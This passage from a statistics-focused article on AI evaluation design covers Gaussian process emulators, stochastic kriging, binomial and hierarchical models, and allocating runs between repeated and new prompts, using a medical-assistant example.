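The vector $k(x)$ holds the covariances between the new point and each tested prompt, $K$ holds those between the tested prompts, and $V$ has the noise variances on its diagonal. The vector $\bar y$ holds the observed shares. Two prompts close together partly repeat each other's information, so the matrix inverse gives them less combined weight than two prompts on opposite sides of the new point.

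Add a second prompt at severity 0.4 that leads to a recommendation in 6 of 10 runs, with a noise variance of 0.024. Both prompts are 0.1 from the new point, but the first gets a weight of 0.52 and the second 0.45 because its result is noisier. The prediction at 0.3 becomes

$$0.5 + 0.52\times(-0.3) + 0.45\times 0.1 = 0.39$$

with a standard deviation of 0.11. That is closer to the true 0.45, and more certain.

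So far the length-scale has been an assumption. In practice, software usually estimates it, along with the prior variance, by *maximum likelihood*. It looks for the values that would have made the observed results most probable. Two prompts are far too few for this:

| Length-scale | Prediction at 0.3 | Standard deviation | Likelihood relative to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 1.21 |
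| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

A length-scale of 0.05 has a slightly higher likelihood than the other two, which would mean that the result for one prompt is almost no help in predicting the results for its neighbours. The difference in likelihood is too small to mean much, but the standard deviation varies threefold depending on which length-scale is used. Software that selects the best value and then treats it as certain will therefore report too little uncertainty. A fully Bayesian analysis avoids this by averaging the predictions over all plausible length-scales, but it takes more computation.

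### Dividing the noise by the number of runs

Geostatisticians call Gaussian process prediction *kriging*. Ankenman, Nelson and Staum (2010), in *Stochastic Kriging for Simulation Metamodeling*, extended it from simulators that always return the same output to simulators with randomness. In *stochastic kriging*, the average result for each input enters the calculation once, with its noise variance divided by its number of runs:

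$$V = \operatorname{diag}\!\left(\frac{v_1}{r_1},\dots,\frac{v_n}{r_n}\right)$$

Now $v_i$ is the variance of a single run at input $i$, which the evaluator estimates from the replicates. The worked example divided this variance, 0.16, by ten. The number of runs can differ between prompts, and the emulator automatically gives more weight to prompts with more runs.

Averaging the repeated runs of each input before fitting the emulator doesn't change its predictions if the noise variances and the kernel stay the same, as *Replication or exploration?* explains. The amount of arithmetic then grows with the cube of the number of inputs instead of the cube of the number of runs. For 400 runs spread over 40 prompts, that is about a thousand times less. In a timing test in *Chapter 10 Heteroskedasticity*, a textbook chapter on noisy simulations, fitting a surface to 100 inputs with up to 50 runs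 each took 162.86 seconds using the separate runs and 0.03 seconds using the averages.

The weak point is the estimate of $v_i$. *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments* (Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski, 2016) lists several problems with it. An input with a single run has no variance estimate, so stochastic kriging cannot use it. Ankenman and colleagues recommend at least ten runs per input, which would limit the medical evaluator to 40 prompts. The estimates also cover only the tested inputs, so Ankenman and colleagues suggest fitting a second Gaussian process to them to predict the noise elsewhere.

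### Modelling the noise as a surface

Binois and colleagues instead fit the surface and its noise together. They use a *heteroskedastic* Gaussian process, meaning one whose noise variance changes across the inputs. It has one process for the average output and another for the logarithm of the noise variance. The logarithm ensures that the variance is positive. Goldberg and colleagues proposed the idea in 1998, but their fitting method required computation that grew with the fourth power of the number of runs. Binois and colleagues fit both surfaces in one optimisation and use averages wherever there are replicates.

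This removes the minimum of ten runs per input. The distance between a single run's result and the fitted surface gives some information about the noise at that input, and neighbouring inputs provide the rest. One test case has 133 measurements of acceleration in simulated motorcycle crashes, taken at 94 different times. Most of those times have only one measurement, so stochastic kriging would not work. A Gaussian process with constant noise fits these data badly. Its margins are wide and its average curve has spurious wiggles before the impact, when the measurements hardly vary. The heteroskedastic version corrects both faults. When there are too few data to support changing noise, the team's software assumes constant noise instead.

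Chat assistants are very different from crash tests, inventories and epidemics, and much of this machinery is unnecessary for yes/no scores because their mean already determines their noise variance. A separate noise surface would use data to estimate that variance again, and might get it wrong. The method is better suited to graded scores, such as a harm rating from 0 to 10, where two prompts can have the same average but very different variation between runs. Baker and colleagues note that the variation in a stochastic simulator can itself be of interest, and an evaluator might similarly want to know where an assistant's answers are erratic.

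### Why zero failures in ten runs is not certainty

Yes/no scores cause a different problem for stochastic kriging. Suppose the evaluator now counts failures to recommend a doctor, and one prompt produces none in ten runs. The observed failure rate is 0, so the estimated noise variance is $0 \times 1/10 = 0$. The emulator then treats the failure rate at that point as zero with no uncertainty, although ten runs can easily miss an occasional failure.

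This error also affects the estimates for other prompts. If one prompt fails in 0 of 10 runs and another at the same coordinates fails in 2 of 10, their average failure rate is 0.10. The emulator returns 0 because it gives all the weight to the result with no apparent noise. The bias is smaller when neither result is extreme. For two prompts that fail in 1 and 3 of 10 runs, weighting by the inverse of the estimated noise gives 0.16 instead of 0.20. Prompts that happen to show few failures appear to be the most precisely measured, so they get more weight and the map understates how often failures occur.

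A *binomial likelihood* avoids this by using the counts directly. If prompt $i$ fails in $c_i$ of $r_i$ runs, then

$$c_i \sim \text{Binomial}(r_i, p_i), \qquad \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = g(x_i)$$

and the Gaussian process describes $g$ instead of the rate itself. The probability of zero failures in ten runs is $(1-p)^{10}$. This is 0.60 for a failure rate of 0.05, 0.35 for 0.1, 0.11 for 0.2 and 0.001 for 0.5. The result therefore counts strongly against high failure rates and hardly at all against low ones.

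The logit link connects $g$ to the rate by converting rates to log-odds. A probit link, which uses the cumulative normal distribution, usually gives almost the same map. Both links keep every predicted rate between 0 and 1, which an ordinary Gaussian process does not guarantee.

Here are the two approaches after zero failures in ten runs, both with a length-scale of 0.2. The ordinary process has the same prior as before. In the binomial version, the log-odds have a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, which covers failure rates from about 0.05 to 0.95.

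| | At the tested prompt | 0.1 away |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process, estimated noise | 0.00, no uncertainty | 0.06 (−0.22 to 0.34) |
| Binomial likelihood, logit link | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.37) | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.52) |

The ranges are approximate 95% intervals. The binomial ones are wide, but ten runs of one prompt do not justify anything narrower.

The link also helps with smoothness. In the running example, the rate of recommending a doctor changes quickly in the middle of the severity scale and flattens out near 0 and 1, so no single length-scale suits the whole surface. On the log-odds scale, the surface changes at a steady pace with severity for any given reluctance.

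The disadvantage is that the exact formulas for the mean and variance no longer apply. The binomial figures in the table come from the Laplace approximation, which replaces the true distribution of $g$ with a normal one centred on its peak. Simulation is slower but more accurate. An evaluator with only ordinary Gaussian process software can use a rough fix, which is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to every prompt before calculating its rate and noise variance. Zero out of 10 then becomes 1 out of 12, a rate of 0.08 with a noise variance of 0.006.

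### Where wording enters

Each prompt also has a wording effect, which its neighbours on the map do not share and which extra runs cannot reduce. In a Gaussian process, this effect belongs in the *nugget*, a variance on the diagonal that is specific to each observation. The diagonal entry of $V$ for prompt $i$ becomes

$$\sigma_w^2 + \frac{v_i}{r_i}$$

The variance $\sigma_w^2$ was 0.0064 for the chest-pain and left-arm prompts. Adding it to the worked example changes the prediction at 0.3 from 0.275 to 0.288, with a standard deviation of 0.18. With ten runs, sampling noise still adds more variance than $\sigma_w^2$ does.

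When a prompt is run many times, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the nugget, the emulator's wording term. If the prompt at severity 0.2 had given 200 recommendations in 1,000 runs, an emulator without this term would estimate the rate there as 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.013. With the term, the standard deviation would be 0.078. It is larger because the runs measure the rate precisely for only one wording, while the map describes an average over wordings.

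Software written for simulators can leave out the wording term without warning, because it commonly treats runs with identical coordinates as replicates and averages them. Suppose the evaluator does 50 runs each of the chest-pain and left-arm prompts, which share the coordinates (0.8, 0.5). The program merges them into 100 runs with an average of 0.77 and calculates a standard error of 0.042, but the standard error should be about 0.070 when wording is included. The evaluator has to keep the prompts separate, for example by giving each one its own random effect.

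With a binomial likelihood, that random effect goes into the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = g(x_i) + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim \text{Normal}(0,\tau^2)$$

Converting $g(x)$ back to a rate then gives the rate for a typical wording, which differs from the average rate over wordings. If $g$ is 2 and $\tau$ is 1, a typical wording has a rate of 0.88, but the average is 0.84, because unfavourable wordings lower the rate by more than favourable ones raise it. A behaviour map needs the average, so the evaluator has to convert to rates first and then average over $b_i$.

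### Regression on groups of prompts

Some coordinates, such as topic or language, have no distances for a kernel to use. *Hierarchical regression* uses group membership instead. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for AI evaluations, developed at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In its simplest form, the log-odds for each group of questions come from a shared normal distribution, and the data determine its centre and spread. Each group's estimate then moves from the group's own average towards the overall average, and moves further when the group has less data. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* or partial pooling.

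The arithmetic is similar to that of the worked prediction. Suppose rates differ between types of medical complaint with a variance of 0.02 around an overall average of 0.5. If the assistant recommends a doctor in 8 of 10 runs for skin complaints, the noise variance is 0.016, the weight on those runs is $0.02/(0.02+0.016) = 0.56$, and the estimated rate for skin complaints is 0.67. With 80 recommendations in 100 runs, the estimate would be 0.78. This kind of hierarchical model is in effect a Gaussian process in which two prompts have correlated rates if they belong to the same group, however much they differ otherwise.

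One of the team's examples uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimates an accuracy of 0.47 on coding and 0.84 on reasoning. A plain average over all the answers would be about 0.78, because most of the questions test reasoning, while the hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains. The midway estimate is more sensible if both domains matter equally, but it still rests on an assumption about what "overall" should mean. UK AISI's *HiBayES* announcement acknowledges that when the team compared Claude with GPT-4o across four benchmarks, the hierarchical model found differences similar to those from conventional tests. The choice of method makes less difference when there are thousands of answers.

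The team's data on AI agents show why a plain binomial model can fail. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks with about ten repeats each, models mostly passed or failed every attempt at a task. A binomial regression in which similar tasks share one success rate cannot reproduce this pattern. A *beta-binomial* model can, because it gives every task its own rate $\theta$, drawn from a distribution centred on the predicted rate $p$:

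$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}\big(\varphi p,\ \varphi(1-p)\big), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\theta) = \frac{p(1-p)}{\varphi+1}$$

This is another way of including a nugget, and $\varphi$ sets its size. The chest-pain and left-arm prompts correspond to a $\varphi$ of about 27. A $\varphi$ of 1 gives the distribution that Wang found for models' accuracy on individual questions, in which half the variance of a score comes from differences between questions. On GAIA, the beta-binomial model fitted better than the plain binomial one.

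*Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, reports similar results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. Repeated evaluations varied more than binomial sampling predicts, even after allowing for differences in task difficulty. The ranking of agents barely changed, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. A plain binomial emulator fitted to agent tasks is therefore likely to give error margins that are too narrow.

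Shrinkage can also be too strong. The example model in *HiBayES* for Claude's two domains uses a prior under which the domains differ by only about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2 to 3 percentage points near a rate of one half. The thousands of answers easily overrode this prior. But if the spread stayed at 0.1, a group with ten runs and a rate near one half would keep only about 2% of its difference from the overall average, so a small group of dangerous prompts would look ordinary. Luettgau and colleagues answer the general worry about priors by noting that priors are explicit, so others can criticise them, and recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting.

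*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical regression with three simpler methods. The regression's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole groups of results. Stability is desirable, but a strong prior will produce stable estimates whether or not they are correct.

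Hierarchical regression is the better choice when most coordinates are categories, or when the evaluator wants to compare several systems or state each factor's effect as a single number. There is also more direct evidence for it on language models than there is for Gaussian processes. But for numerical coordinates, the evaluator must choose the shape of the relationship in advance. In the running example, a regression with terms for severity, reluctance and their product would fit perfectly with four coefficients and need less data than a Gaussian process. Without the product term, the regression would miss the reluctant emergency patients, whereas a Gaussian process can find such a pattern even if nobody anticipated it.

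### Neural networks and whole distributions

A *neural-network ensemble* consists of several networks trained on the same results from different random starting points. The evaluator averages their predictions and measures uncertainty by how much those predictions differ. An ensemble can be trained on far more data than an ordinary Gaussian process, and its networks can learn which combinations of hundreds of embedding values affect behaviour. It therefore suits someone with tens of thousands of scored messages from a service's logs. With 40 prompts, the predictions would depend heavily on arbitrary training settings. The networks may also make similar predictions in a region without data, which would make the map look reliable there. A Gaussian process with a sensible length-scale would return to its wide prior in that region.

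All the emulators so far predict an average or a rate. For yes/no scores the rate determines the whole distribution, but for graded scores it doesn't. An assistant with an average harm rating of 2 out of 10 might always score close to 2, or it might usually score 1 and occasionally 9. *Generalized lambda models* predict the full distribution of outputs at every point. Giannoukou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MF-GLaM*, describe it through its quantile function, which gives the value that a fraction $u$ of the outputs fall below:

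$$Q(u) = \lambda_1 + \frac{A(u)-B(u)}{\lambda_2}, \qquad A(u) = \frac{u^{\lambda_3}-1}{\lambda_3}, \qquad B(u) = \frac{(1-u)^{\lambda_4}-1}{\lambda_4}$$

The parameter $\lambda_1$ sets the location, $\lambda_2$ sets the scale (a larger value means a narrower spread), and $\lambda_3$ and $\lambda_4$ shape the lower and upper tails. If both shape parameters are 1, $A(u)-B(u)$ simplifies to $2u-1$, and the outputs are spread evenly between $\lambda_1 - 1/\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_1 + 1/\lambda_2$. Each of the four parameters varies with the inputs according to a polynomial, and the software finds the coefficients by maximum likelihood.

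The method doesn't need repeated runs of the same input, because it fits its polynomials to runs from different inputs together. An evaluator could run 400 prompts once each and still estimate how often a harm rating exceeds 8 in each region. But the estimated distribution would then mix sampling noise with wording effects.

The family also covers only distributions with a single peak (or none, like the even spread). The lengths of a language model's answers may well have two peaks, for instance if it either refuses in one line or answers at length. A single-peaked curve would put many predicted lengths in between, where few real answers fall. Giannoukou and colleagues tested their method on two synthetic models and an earthquake simulation, so it is not yet clear how well it would work on language models.

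### Where a Gaussian process struggles

Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of distinct inputs, so doubling the prompts multiplies the work by eight. This hardly matters for 40 or 400 prompts, where the runs cost far more than fitting the surface. It matters for 100,000 logged messages, each sent once, because there are no repeated runs to average and every message counts as a distinct input. Statisticians have developed approximations that use only nearby points or a small set of representative ones. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) is part of the effort to extend models whose noise varies across inputs to datasets of this size.

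High-dimensional embeddings are a more serious obstacle, because distances in many dimensions tend to be similar. If points are drawn at random from a cube with 256 dimensions and sides of length 1, nearly all pairs are between 6.0 and 7.0 apart. With a length-scale of 0.2, no two prompts would have a measurable correlation, and the map would be flat at the prior mean except at the tested prompts. A length-scale of 6.5 would put nearly all correlations between 0.56 and 0.65, so every tested prompt would affect every prediction about equally and the map would be close to a single average. Real embeddings are less extreme than random points because texts cluster by subject. Still, 40 prompts cannot determine 256 separate length-scales, so a Gaussian process works better with a few rated features or a heavily reduced embedding.

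Where behaviour changes abruptly, the emulator's predictions can be badly wrong even when their estimated uncertainty is small. Suppose a developer's rule makes the assistant recommend a doctor 10% of the time below a severity of 0.6 and 90% of the time above it. The evaluator tests prompts at 0.5 and 0.7 and observes 1 and 9 recommendations in ten runs. With the prior mean, variance and length-scale of the worked example, the ordinary Gaussian process predicts a rate of 0.43 at severity 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The true rate is 0.10, almost four standard deviations away. The evaluator couldn't detect this error from the two results alone, because a smooth rise from 0.1 to 0.9 would fit them just as well.

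A shorter length-scale would fit the jump better, but the kernel applies the same length-scale everywhere, so the map would become less certain even where the advice hardly changes. Binois and colleagues generally prefer the Matérn family of kernels, which allow rougher surfaces than the squared-exponential kernel but still blur a jump. An evaluator can also divide the space into regions and fit each one separately. *Chapter 10 Heteroskedasticity* cautions that this works less well when the true surface is smooth and the noise is large, and yes/no scores are usually very noisy. An evaluator who knows about the rule can add a coordinate for whether a prompt falls above or below the threshold. Otherwise, the close pairs of prompts in the design may reveal the jump.

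## Should the next run repeat a prompt or try a new one?

An emulator can use any mix of repeats and new prompts, but the evaluator still has to choose the mix. Repeating a prompt makes the estimate of its behaviour rate more certain, while a new prompt gives information about another wording or another part of the input space. The better choice depends on whether the evaluator wants an average, a map, or reliable estimates for particular prompts.

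### Averages

When a new prompt costs no more than a repeat, the best way to estimate an average is, as noted earlier, to run as many prompts as possible once each. With $n$ randomly chosen prompts and $r$ runs of each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_B^2 + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{r}\right)$$

Suppose the variance between prompts, $\sigma_B^2$, is 0.04 and the sampling variance, $\sigma_S^2$, is 0.16. There are many ways to use 400 runs:

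| Prompts | Runs of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.024 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.049 |

Sampling noise contributes the same $0.16/400$ to the variance in every row. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for language models that judge other models' outputs. With a fixed number of calls to the judge, testing more items reduces the variance from differences between items, while the main part of the noise from the calls stays constant.

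This changes if a new prompt costs more than a repeat. Let $c_p$ be the cost of writing and rating a prompt and $c_r$ the cost of a run. A budget $C$ then pays for $n = C/(c_p + r c_r)$ prompts, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{1}{C}\,(c_p + r c_r)\left(\sigma_B^2 + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{r}\right)$$

Only two of the terms in this product depend on $r$. One, $r c_r \sigma_B^2$, grows with the number of repeats, and the other, $c_p\sigma_S^2/r$, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs per prompt is

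$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_B^2}}$$

Suppose a doctor charges $2.50 to write and rate a prompt, and a run costs 10 cents. The cost ratio is 25 and the variance ratio is 4, so $r^*$ is 10. With a budget of $140, the choices look like this:

| Runs of each prompt | Prompts the budget allows | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 46 | 0.040 |
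| 10 | 40 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 31 | 0.039 |

Using half or twice the best number of runs makes little difference, so rough guesses at the costs and variances are enough. If a doctor also had to score every output, raising the cost of a run to $1, the best number would fall to about three.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, derive a similar formula for language models that stand in for people in experiments comparing two versions of a product. If each of $n$ simulated participants answers $r$ times, the answers are as informative as those of $n/(1+\lambda/r)$ participants without sampling noise, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of sampling variance to variance between participants. They suggest that five to ten answers per participant bring this number close to $n$. But that holds only when $\lambda$ is small. When $\lambda$ is 4, as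 in the medical example, 40 prompts are only as informative as 22 prompts without sampling noise after five runs each, and 29 after ten.

### How sure is the average?

If the evaluator draws prompts at random from a large population and runs each once, the spread of the scores gives a valid standard error for the population's average, because it includes both the variation between prompts and the variation between runs of the same prompt. Single runs are less useful when the evaluator cares only about a fixed list of prompts.

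*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers how to estimate the average result for 880 coding tasks, with five planned runs each, without doing all 4,400 runs. Suppose one run of every task gives a pass rate of 40%. If 40% of the tasks would pass all five runs and the rest would fail all five, the estimate is exact. If every task would pass two of its five runs, the estimate could be off by chance. Single runs look the same in both cases, so a valid confidence interval has to be wide enough for the second case even when the first is true. Repeating tasks can distinguish the cases, because two runs of the same task would always agree in the first case and would disagree 60% of the time in the second.

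Their method runs every task once, repeats a random subset, and uses the number of disagreements to set the interval's width. They tested it by resampling recorded results for 16 model configurations on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. With 880 first runs and 220 repeats, the 95% interval was narrower than one from 1,100 results drawn at random in 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Some of this gain comes from covering every task, but the repeats clearly helped too, since the interval was typically less than half as wide as one that used the same runs but ignored the disagreements.

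Elsewhere, the method rarely gave a narrower interval than random sampling. It did so in 6 of 144 conditions on agent tasks with up to two attempts per planned run, and in 27 of 528 conditions on series of up to 1,000 responses. Its theoretical advantage depends on runs of the same task mostly agreeing, which is unlikely for prompts that produce the behaviour about half the time.

### Maps

For a map, the evaluator also has to consider how far each untested point is from the tested ones. In the Gaussian process example, the evaluator wanted the rate at a severity of 0.3. Keep the prior variance of 0.09 and the length-scale of 0.2, and let every run have a sampling variance of 0.16:

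| Runs | Standard deviation at 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 10 at severity 0.2 | 0.175 |
| 100 at severity 0.2 | 0.145 |
| Unlimited runs at severity 0.2 | 0.141 |
| 10 at 0.2 and 10 at 0.4 | 0.107 |
| 50 at 0.2 and 50 at 0.4 | 0.068 |

Twenty runs at two severities are more informative than any number of runs at one severity. After 100 runs at severity 0.2, the evaluator knows the rate at that severity well, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about how much the rate changes between 0.2 and 0.3.

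These figures assume that the length-scale is known, that noise is equal everywhere and that wording has no effect. The length-scale assumption matters most. If the length-scale were 1 instead of 0.2, twenty runs at severity 0.2 would leave a standard deviation of 0.090, and ten at each severity would leave 0.086. On a surface that smooth, the number of runs matters much more than their location. Runs at a single location also can't be used to estimate the length-scale.

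### New wordings at the same coordinates

On a map of prompts, a "repeat" can mean running the same text again or running a new text at the same coordinates. The difference is large when wording matters. With $m$ texts at one point and $r$ runs of each, the estimate of the average rate there has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m} + \frac{v}{mr}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the wording variance and $v$ the sampling variance of one run. Suppose $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.02, which means that the rates of different texts have a standard deviation of 0.14. This is a larger wording effect than in the chest-pain and left-arm pair. With $v$ still at 0.16, twenty runs give these results:

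| Texts | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.095 |

Running a single text more times can never bring the standard error below 0.141. Wording also changes the comparison at severity 0.3. One hundred runs of one text at severity 0.2 now leave a standard deviation of 0.183 at 0.3, while running ten different texts at 0.2 and ten at 0.4 once each leaves 0.111.

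An evaluator who wants more data at a particular severity and reluctance should usually write another prompt with the same values. Repeating the old prompt is better only if new prompts are expensive, or if the evaluator needs to know something that new prompts can't show.

### What exact repeats are for

Only exact repeats of a prompt separate sampling noise from wording effects. If a prompt produces the behaviour with probability $p$, two runs of it disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so half the share of disagreeing pairs estimates the average sampling variance across prompts.

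The evaluator might choose 40 points on the map, write five texts for each and run every text twice, for a total of 400 runs. If the true sampling variance were 0.16 and the true wording variance were 0.02, the standard error at each point would be 0.141, compared with 0.134 for ten texts run once each. Running each text twice would also give the evaluator 200 pairs, from which they could estimate the sampling variance with a standard error of about 0.016. The estimate of the wording variance would be much less certain relative to its size, with a standard error of roughly 0.014 even if that variance were the same across the whole map. Measuring wording effects accurately would require several times as many texts.

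Running one text ten times at each of the 40 points would measure sampling noise better. But wording effects would still be mixed up with real changes in the surface, and only the emulator's smoothness assumption could separate them.

Repeats also save computing time when fitting the emulator, but with only 400 runs that hardly matters.

### A rule for the next run

In *Replication or exploration?*, Binois and colleagues work out when returning to a tested input reduces the emulator's overall error more than trying a new one. They measure that error by the *integrated mean-squared prediction error* (IMSPE), which adds up the emulator's variance over the whole input space:

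$$I = \int s^2(x)\,dx$$

If the kernel and noise are known, $s^2(x)$ depends on where the runs are but not on their results. The evaluator can therefore calculate how much a run would help before doing it. After ten runs at severity 0.2, $I$ is 0.065 over severities from 0 to 1. Ten more runs at 0.2 would reduce it to 0.063, while ten runs at 0.8 would reduce it to 0.040. The new severity helps more because most of the range is still untested.

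New inputs become less useful as the gaps between tested inputs fill up. With a length-scale of 0.2, the rates at severities of 0.40 and 0.42 have a correlation of 0.995, so a run at either gives almost the same information. Binois and colleagues prove that the best next run is a repeat if the noise at every untried input is above a threshold, which they calculate from the runs so far. In their illustration, two possible noise patterns match at the five tested inputs but differ in the gaps between those inputs. The best next run repeats the second tested input if the noise in the gaps is high, and tries a new input if it is low. When noise is the same everywhere, repeats are most often optimal at the edges of the input space.

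Choosing only the best next run can be short-sighted, because a new input can be repeated later. The team therefore compares short plans. For a horizon of three, the method considers four plans, each with three repeats and one new input, which comes first, second, third or last. The method computes $I$ at the end of each plan and picks the plan with the smallest value, but carries out only its first step before planning again. In the team's example, the best plan was three repeats followed by a new input, so the next run was a repeat. Longer horizons tend to produce more repeats because more of the plans start with one.

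Binois and colleagues tested the method on four problems:

- On a one-dimensional function with uneven noise, they allowed 500 runs. Actively considering repeats cut the number of distinct inputs by more than half without reducing accuracy. One of the two most accurate versions used only 60 inputs, with up to about 30 runs at some of them.
- On 1,000 simulated surfaces with 200 runs each, choosing runs one at a time with a model of the changing noise gave the most accurate averages. A fixed grid of 40 inputs with random numbers of repeats gave better estimates of the noise itself. With a model that assumed constant noise, choosing runs one at a time was not significantly better than an even grid.
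- On an epidemic simulator, all versions predicted the average about equally well. The versions with the most repeats gave the best overall predictions once the noise estimates counted too, and took about a third of the computing time.
- On an inventory simulator with less noise relative to the signal, short horizons and more new inputs worked better. A version that aimed for five runs per input explored far too little.

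The inventory result is a good reason not to fix the number of repeats in advance. There, a version that adjusted its horizon eventually did as well as the best fixed horizon, and by the end it had averaged fewer than two runs per input.

Yes/no scores from a language model are probably closer to the noisier problems. In the medical example, the surface has a variance of 0.067, while wording and sampling together add a variance of 0.183 to each score. The results therefore suggest that returning to the same coordinates would lose little accuracy, but Binois and colleagues did not test language models, and their simulators have no wording effects. On a behaviour map, the closest equivalent to one of their repeats is a new text at the same coordinates, because its wording effect is independent of those already tested. Their work doesn't support running a single sentence thirty times.

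### Giving some prompts more runs than others

Once the evaluator has chosen the prompts, equal numbers of runs are rarely the best use of the budget. For a Gaussian process, Ankenman and colleagues' approximation, which Binois and colleagues use to adjust the horizon, gives input $i$ a share of the runs proportional to

$$\sqrt{v_i\,K_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the noise variance of one run of prompt $i$, and $K_i$ measures how much the emulator's predictions across the map depend on that prompt. An isolated prompt therefore gets more runs than an equally noisy prompt with close neighbours.

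For a simple average over a fixed list, every prompt counts equally and only the standard deviation $\sqrt{v_i}$ matters. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, and *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, proposes it for language models. To make the largest single error as small as possible, the evaluator should instead give each prompt runs in proportion to its variance. Here is how the rules divide 400 runs among four prompts from the example:

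| Prompt (behaviour rate) | Equal | By standard deviation | By variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, willing user (0.98) | 100 | 40 | 14 |
| Trivial symptoms (0.12) | 100 | 92 | 74 |
| Moderate symptoms, willing user (0.73) | 100 | 126 | 138 |
| Emergency, flat refusal (0.50) | 100 | 142 | 174 |
| **Standard error of the average** | **0.019** | **0.018** | **0.019** |
| **Largest standard error for one prompt** | **0.050** | **0.042** | **0.038** |

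Repeating prompts more often when their scores vary more barely improves the estimate of the average, because the standard deviation of a yes/no score changes little between rates of about 0.2 and 0.8. It is more useful for improving the estimate for the worst-measured prompt. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) applies this idea to language models that score responses. Its method estimates each response's variance as the scores arrive and sends more queries where the variance seems high. On two datasets of human preferences, the method's largest error was smaller than that of equal allocation with the same query budget.

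All these rules need variances that the evaluator doesn't know at the start. *Position* suggests a pilot that runs every prompt a few times to estimate the variances, then dividing the remaining runs by Neyman allocation. This can go wrong with yes/no scores. If the system fails a prompt one time in ten, it still has a 59% chance of passing all five runs in a five-run pilot. The prompt's estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it gets no further runs.

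### Repeats for a fixed list of prompts

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know which prompts on a list are reliable. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, an extended version of the paper by Longjohn and colleagues, choose repeats for this purpose. They describe what is known about each prompt's rate with a *Beta distribution*, which covers the values from 0 to 1. If the distribution is Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ before any runs, then after $c$ scores of 1 in $r$ runs it becomes

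$$\text{Beta}(\alpha + c,\ \beta + r - c)$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 1, all rates are equally likely at first. After ten runs that all score 1, the distribution is Beta(11, 1), which has a mean of 0.92. Unlike the pilot estimate, it still allows for occasional failures.

Suppose the evaluator wants to count the prompts whose rate exceeds a threshold $\nu$. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that a prompt's rate is at or below $\nu$. That prompt then adds $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ to the variance of the count. For each prompt, the method computes how much one more run would be expected to reduce this term, and runs the prompt with the largest reduction. With a threshold of 0.95, the calculation gives:

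| Results so far | Probability that the rate exceeds 0.95 | Expected reduction from one more run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.43 | 0.0089 |
| No runs | 0.05 | 0.0023 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.0014 |
| 5 of 10 | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |

The next run goes to the prompt that has passed every run so far, because its true pass rate could still be above or below the 0.95 threshold. Neyman allocation would favour the prompt that passed 5 of 10 runs, since its scores vary the most, but that prompt's pass rate is almost certainly below 0.95, so more runs wouldn't change the count of prompts on each side of the threshold.

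The expected reduction depends on the unknown rate. The *greedy* version of the method uses the mean of the Beta distribution. The other version, *Thompson sampling*, draws a random value from the distribution, which sometimes leads it to try prompts that look less promising. Kher and colleagues compared both with running all prompts equally often. The greedy version was slightly more efficient than Thompson sampling, and these were its savings:

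| Test | Prompts | Runs saved by the greedy version |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two models gives the better answer (MT-Bench) | 80 | More than 50% |
| Household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld) | 15 | 43–44% |
| Web-search questions (GAIA) | 27 | 43–44% |
| Refusing harmful requests (JailbreakBench), threshold 0.95 | 100 | No significant saving |
| The same requests, threshold 0.8 or lower | 100 | 54–84% |

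The refusal result arises because confirming a very high refusal rate takes many runs. With a uniform prior on its refusal rate, a prompt needs 58 refusals in a row before there is a 95% probability that the rate exceeds 0.95. For a threshold of 0.8, it needs 13. Since gpt-4o-mini refused nearly all the requests almost every time, nearly every prompt needed many more runs at the higher threshold, and choosing between them gained little. With a lower threshold, the method could quickly classify most prompts and concentrate on the few uncertain ones. An evaluator with strict reliability requirements should therefore expect smaller savings in runs when the system behaves well on most prompts.

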